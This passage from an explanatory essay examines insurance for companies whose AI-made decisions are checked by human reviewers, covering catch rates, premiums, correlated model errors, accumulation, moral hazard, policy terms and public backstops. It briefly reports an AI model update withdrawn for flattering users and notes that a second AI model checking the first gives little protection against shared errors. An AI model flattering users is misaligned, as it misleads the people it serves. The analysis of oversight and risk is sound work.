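With a 70% catch rate and $400 per missed error, a $5 check pays when a decision has more than a 1.8% chance of being wrong. Suppose a filter picks out the riskiest tenth of decisions and these contain 600 of the 1,000 errors:

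| Decisions checked | Errors caught | Claims saved | Saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 700 | $280,000 | $2.80 |
| Riskiest 10,000 | 420 | $168,000 | $16.80 |
| Other 90,000 | 280 | $112,000 | $1.24 |

The company could spend ten minutes on each of the riskiest decisions and one minute on each of the rest. Its savings would depend heavily on how well the filter separates right decisions from wrong ones. If the filter did this only as well as Xu and colleagues' score did for coding tasks, the riskiest tenth would contain about 220 errors, and the saving would drop to about $6 per check, barely more than the cost.

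Xu and colleagues assume much higher review costs, from $20 for simple tasks to $220 for financial ones. At $20 per review, the invented company should check a decision only if it has at least a 7% chance of being wrong. Paying this much for a review makes more sense where a single mistake is expensive. In the database example, an $80 review that prevented 70% of the expected loss would save about $4,500.

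These calculations include only claims. A company that stopped checking its low-risk decisions would also leave more customers with a wrong answer and no compensation, and it might break a promise or a law that requires a person to decide.

The following comparison of the company's choices uses the premium from the seeded test. The cover-only premium is what the insurer would charge if it knew that nobody checks the decisions.

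| Choice | Cost of review | Premium | Expected claims the company pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cover only | $0 | $619,200 | $0 | $619,200 |
| Review only | $50,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Review and cover | $50,000 | $204,200 | $0 | $254,200 |

Cover is a very expensive substitute for review. It can also make review more valuable, because each dollar of expected claims adds about $1.45 to the premium. If the insurer fully credited the reviewers' work, a check would be worth about $4.06 to the insured company, up from $2.80. The company would save nothing on its premium by checking if the insurer ignored the catch rate.

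Review with full cover costs the company an average of $84,200 a year more than review alone. That is a lot to pay for protection against a steady flow of $8,000 claims. A company that can afford those claims would do better to pay the first $200,000 of losses each year itself and insure the rest. If claims arrived independently at the usual rate, their total would exceed $200,000 in fewer than one year in 100. The insurer's main remaining risk would be a single fault that caused many wrong decisions at once.

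## Simultaneous losses, reduced care and the policy terms that limit them

A fault that made many of the hypothetical company's decisions wrong at once could do the same at other companies. Insurers call this build-up of losses across many policies from one cause accumulation. Insurance can also weaken the company's incentive to review decisions carefully, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. Policy terms can limit both problems, but most of these terms also reduce the company's protection.

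### Why reviewers at different companies fail together

An insurer that covers a thousand houses far apart from each other can predict its yearly fire claims fairly well, because one fire rarely makes another more likely. Losses at companies that use AI are less independent, because many of these companies rely on the same providers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for foundation models. A faulty update to one of their models could send the same plausible error to reviewers at thousands of companies on the same day.

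Suppose such an update makes 10% of the invented company's decisions wrong in a new way, and reviewers catch 45% of these errors, as they do with other near misses. The company makes about 1,920 decisions a week, so reviewers would miss about 106 of the new errors each week, which would cost $42,000 in claims at $400 each. If nobody fixed the fault for a year, reviewers would miss 5,500 errors and the cost would reach $2.2 million. A thousand similar companies would lose $2.2 billion. Having different reviewers at each company would do little to reduce the insurer's losses, because although some teams would catch more of the new errors than others, every team would have far more errors to catch.

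The loss therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody notices. The override rate is a poor guide to how many errors reviewers miss, but a rise in it could alert the company to the fault. The company's reviewers normally override about 52 decisions a week, and the fault would raise that to about 138. But if they caught only 5% of the new errors, the number would rise by about ten, which could easily be chance. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a week because many users found it too flattering. Users would take longer to notice a model that wrongly refused a few more loans.

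Switching to another provider's model may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across providers. Part of the agreement probably arises because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, but a human reviewer is also likely to accept a tempting answer.

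Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

Equivalent number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

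Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. A company that uses a second AI model to check the first may therefore gain little protection against shared errors.

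People may be slower to adopt these errors. Spiro tested whether skilled human forecasters moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT's release and found no detectable effect. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters could also choose whether to consult an AI model, whereas a reviewer is usually shown the AI's answer.

Companies can also share the software in which reviewers approve decisions. If a popular approval screen hides what a command will do, reviewers at every company that uses it miss the same information, whichever AI model they use. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, that affected every agent on the platform and could have leaked customer data. Security researchers have found most such flaws before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

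A court ruling or a news story can cause simultaneous claims without any new errors. If an appeal court decided that approving a refusal in two seconds was negligent, customers of many companies might sue over old decisions. The chance that a missed error leads to a claim would then rise for all those companies at the same time.

According to Trout and colleagues, no shared AI fault of this kind has yet produced a major insured loss. They note that providers fix flaws quickly and that most developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup is useful when a model stops working, but less so when the model keeps producing plausible mistakes, because nobody knows to switch.

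### The risk that more policies cannot spread

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the risk that remains however many policies an insurer sells. Each year there is a probability q of a common shock that hits every policy. As the number of policies grows, ordinary good and bad luck averages out, and the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shock year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

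Suppose an insurer covers many companies like the invented one. In an ordinary year each loses $120,000 on average, and there is a 1% chance each year of a shock that raises the average to $12 million. The difference is $11.88 million, so the standard deviation is:

√(0.01 × 0.99) × $11.88 million = about $1.18 million per policy

For comparison, ordinary variation in the number of claims has a standard deviation of $31,000 for one policy and about $1,000 per policy across a thousand policies. Selling more policies does not reduce the $1.18 million.

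A company could owe $12 million even if only some of its decisions were wrong, for example if a publicised fault led to 3,000 missed errors and half of the affected customers claimed $8,000 each. A thousand such companies would owe $12 billion. At the $204,200 annual premium from the seeded test, covering that would take about 59 years of premiums from all of them. The shock also nearly doubles each company's long-run average loss, from $120,000 to $238,800 a year, so a premium based on ordinary years would be far too low.

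Nobody has the data to say whether 1% is right. With a 0.1% chance, the standard deviation would still be about $375,000. The insurer could reduce the standard deviation by spreading its policies across AI providers. If a third of its customers used each of three providers, and each provider had an independent 1% chance of a fault, it would fall from $1.18 million to about $680,000. The reduction would be smaller if the providers' models tended to fail together.

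### How cover can reduce care

Once a company has insurance, careful review may no longer save it money. Suppose the invented company buys full cover at a price fixed for the year, then dismisses half of its reviewers and gives the rest twice as many cases per hour. It saves $25,000 in wages. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 50%, expected claims rise by $80,000. Without insurance, the company would lose $55,000 a year, but with full cover it gains $25,000 and the insurer pays the extra claims.

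The insurer might not notice. The records would still contain a named person's approval for every decision, but not how much attention she paid.

Insurance rarely removes every reason for care. The company could still lose customers and face fines, and its managers may not want to treat people badly. More claims would also raise its premium at renewal, but slowly. Under the square-root rule for weighing a company's own record, a year of thinner review would cost it about $13,700 in lost discount, less than the $25,000 it saves. After five years the lost discount would be about $30,600 a year, but by then the AI system and the managers might both have changed.

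*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes measures that make a loss smaller, such as backing up a database, from measures that make it less likely, which include most human review. Insurance tends to replace measures that make losses smaller. It can encourage measures that make losses less likely, but only if they lower the premium. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) examines two partial remedies for reduced care. The insurer can leave the customer with part of each loss, or observe how careful the customer is and adjust the premium or payout accordingly.

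### How the worst reviewers drive out the best

Adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst reviewers are the keenest to buy, can push up the price even if cover changes nobody's behaviour. Take three companies that differ only in their catch rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. Their expected annual losses are $40,000, $120,000 and $200,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, the premium depends on which of them still buy cover:

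| Catch rates of the companies still buying | Average expected loss | Premium for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% and 50% | $120,000 | $192,300 |
| 70% and 50% | $160,000 | $250,400 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $308,400 |

At $192,300, the company with the best reviewers would pay almost five times its expected loss and would probably leave. The insurer would then have to raise the price, which would give the middle company a reason to leave too. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated market for agent insurance, where low-risk customers left and high-risk financial customers made up a growing share of those who remained. Real companies may stay longer than simulated ones because, according to CSIS, business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have insurance.

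The insurer could sort the companies by offering a choice of contracts, an idea that the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed in 1976. Suppose it offers full cover, or a policy that costs $80,000 less but leaves the company to pay the first $5,000 of every claim. The company with a 90% catch rate expects five claims, so it would pay $25,000 itself and save $55,000 overall with the cheaper policy. The company with a 50% catch rate expects 25 claims, so it would pay $125,000 itself and do better with full cover. The insurer can tell the companies apart by their choices, but only if they know their own catch rates, and the careful company ends up with less protection.

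An insurer could use a seeded test before the policy begins and another during the year to tell whether an insured company was a bad risk from the start or became careless later. It cannot tell this from claims alone.

### What cyber insurers achieved

The closest evidence on whether insurers make their customers more careful comes from cyber insurance, and it is mixed. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance further attacks.

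Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have contributed to this difference, but firms that buy insurance may also have been more careful to begin with. Cyber insurers eventually agreed on some minimum controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues think that earlier pressure from reinsurers and oversight bodies could have spread multi-factor authentication sooner and made the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 less severe.

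Because human review is harder to verify than a login control, insurers will probably influence it less unless they pay for seeded tests.

### Terms that share losses or reveal care

| Term | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | Gives the company a reason to prevent routine losses | The company pays those losses itself |
| Coinsurance | Gives the company a share of every loss, however large | A very large loss could still ruin it |
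| Limit or sublimit | Caps the insurer's bill in a bad year | The company bears everything above the cap |
| Aggregation clause | Settles whether related claims count as one loss | Disputes over what "related" means |
| Exclusion of upstream model failure | Removes the largest shared losses | May remove cover for most oversight failures |
| Periodic seeded tests | Reveal a falling catch rate | Staff time, and results that claimants may obtain |
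| Usage monitoring | Reveals growth in AI use and dependence on one model | The company discloses business data |
| Mid-term repricing | Keeps the premium in line with the risk | The company cannot be sure of its costs |

Under coinsurance, the company pays a fixed percentage of each loss. The invented company saves $25,000 by halving its review time but causes $80,000 of extra claims, so the cut loses it money if its share is above about 31%. At 20%, it would pay $16,000 of the extra claims and still gain $9,000, while at 35% it would pay $28,000 and lose $3,000. A 35% share would also require it to pay $42,000 a year of its ordinary claims.

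Thinner review produces ten extra claims, so with a deductible of $2,500 per claim the company would bear $25,000 of the extra $80,000, about the same as with 31% coinsurance. A $200,000 annual deductible would give a stronger incentive, because the company would bear about $64,000 of the extra $80,000 in an average year. But if a model fault used up the deductible in March, careful review would save the company nothing on claims for the rest of the year. Adding coinsurance above the deductible would preserve some incentive to review carefully.

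Limits reduce the insurer's loss from a common shock more than other policy terms do. With a limit of $1 million per company per year, the shock would cost the insurer at most $1 billion across a thousand policies instead of $12 billion. The standard deviation per policy would fall from $1.18 million to about $88,000. Each company would then bear $11 million. A sublimit, which caps payment for one type of loss, could apply only to faults in a shared model and leave the full limit available for everything else.

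#### When many claims count as one

Deductibles and limits often apply to each loss, so somebody has to decide how many losses there were. Suppose one model fault leads to 500 claims of $8,000 against the invented company, $4 million in all. Its policy has a $3,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per loss, with no annual limit. If each claim is a separate loss, the company pays $1.5 million and the insurer pays $2.5 million. If all 500 claims are one loss, the company pays $3 million and the insurer pays $1 million.

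Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI insurance policies state what makes losses related, for example that similar errors came from the same faulty dataset. Even if the errors may share a cause, a human reviewer approved each one separately, so either side could argue that there were 500 separate acts of carelessness. The clause should specify whether the model's fault or the reviewer's approval determines the count.

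Trout and colleagues think excluding upstream model failures is currently the most workable way to control accumulation, but a broad exclusion could also remove cover for most oversight failures. A narrower exclusion could apply only when the same fault harmed customers of many companies. The insurer would still pay for isolated errors that the insured company's reviewers missed, but the company might wait months to learn how many others the fault had affected.

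Xu and colleagues propose matching policy terms to the evidence, with ordinary cover where a log clearly shows what an agent did, such as changing a database. For disputed claims about a model's output, they suggest coinsurance and sublimits. They also suggest separate arrangements for faults that a model update causes across many customers.

#### Checks during the policy year

An insurer could split the yearly seeded test into quarterly ones. For the invented company, each test would contain 75 planted errors, and the insurer would investigate if reviewers caught 45 or fewer. A team with a true catch rate of 70% would trigger a needless investigation in about 4% of quarters. If the rate fell to 50%, the test would detect the drop about 97% of the time. Preparing the year's 300 errors would still cost about $9,000. The company must not know which weeks contain planted errors, or it could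 bring in extra reviewers for them.

Usage monitoring can help an insurer track changes in its exposure. If the company doubled its AI decisions to 200,000 a year, its expected claims would double to $240,000 while its premium stayed the same. Trout and colleagues also want AI providers to pass on the model version and how often an agent takes high-impact actions. With such data from all its customers, an insurer could see how many depend on the same model. But the provider may not be a neutral source, since the insurer might later seek to recover money from it.

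Mid-term repricing lets the insurer act on what it learns, but it can easily misprice the policy if it relies on the catch rate alone. The update that removed 400 obvious errors cut the catch rate to 53% but also lowered the expected loss to $112,000. An insurer that still assumed 1,000 errors a year would expect losses of about $187,000 and raise the premium. It should therefore measure the AI system's error rate again before changing the price. A cap on mid-year increases would also help, because a company buys insurance partly to make its costs predictable.

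### Who should check the company

Many insurers would rather rely on a certificate than test every customer themselves. AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, requires systems to reach set scores in quarterly performance tests, and AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The international standard ISO 42001 covers AI management more broadly and sets no minimum scores. Frequent testing suits a technology that changes quickly, but the certifier would have to test the human reviewers as well as the AI system to detect a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 50%.

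Trout and colleagues say they tried to compare the standards evenly, and they disclose that three of them work for AIUC. AIUC has a commercial reason to certify leniently, because it cannot sell a policy to an applicant that fails. The insurers that carry the risk can counter this by choosing the auditors or making AIUC's earnings depend on later claims.

Trout and colleagues write that an insurer could refuse claims if a company falls out of compliance with a standard. If the requirements change every quarter, a careful company could miss a minor one and lose its cover. The policy should allow time to correct a lapse, and the insurer should still pay for losses that the lapse did not cause.

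Insurers have successfully set standards before. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. It still certifies products, though insurers no longer fund it.

CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against set standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and courts will give a successful verification some weight as evidence. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August 2026, would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms the verification covers. A claimant could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier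 or hidden a serious risk. Such strong protection could reduce care, since a company might employ fewer reviewers after passing.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that depends on a client's fees would still have a reason to please that client. A regulator could remove most of that pressure by assigning verifiers instead of letting companies choose them. CSIS received funding for its report from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model.

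### Losses too large for private insurers

A $12 billion shock could bankrupt an insurer that covered all thousand companies, but the private market as a whole could probably absorb it. Trout and colleagues think that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, which they put at roughly $50 billion. The same shock at 10,000 companies would cost $120 billion.

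One proposal is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Trout and colleagues credit it and the industry's inspection body with improving safety after the Three Mile Island accident. A mutual of leading AI developers could similarly inspect its members and fund safety research. The main objection is that few members would share each loss, and their models may fail together. A mutual of companies that use AI could have thousands of members, but a fault in a shared model would force it to demand extra money from them when they were all facing claims.

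Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds bring in capital from outside the insurance industry, but at a high price. They provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

CSIS recommends a public backstop for the largest losses, based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. An AI version might have a similar first layer and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

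The main objection to a government backstop is that companies and insurers may take less care if taxpayers will pay for the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism backstop, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect. CSIS argues that an AI backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out, but even then it could encourage insurers to cover companies with careless reviewers. Charging for the backstop and making the industry pay first would reduce this risk.

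A backstop would also need a clear trigger. Everyone can see which reactor has had an accident, but an AI fault might appear as thousands of small claims against unrelated companies. Merck's insurers said that an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024. The government would need the companies' logs to prove that thousands of wrongly approved decisions came from one model fault, so it could require companies to keep those logs as a condition of the backstop.
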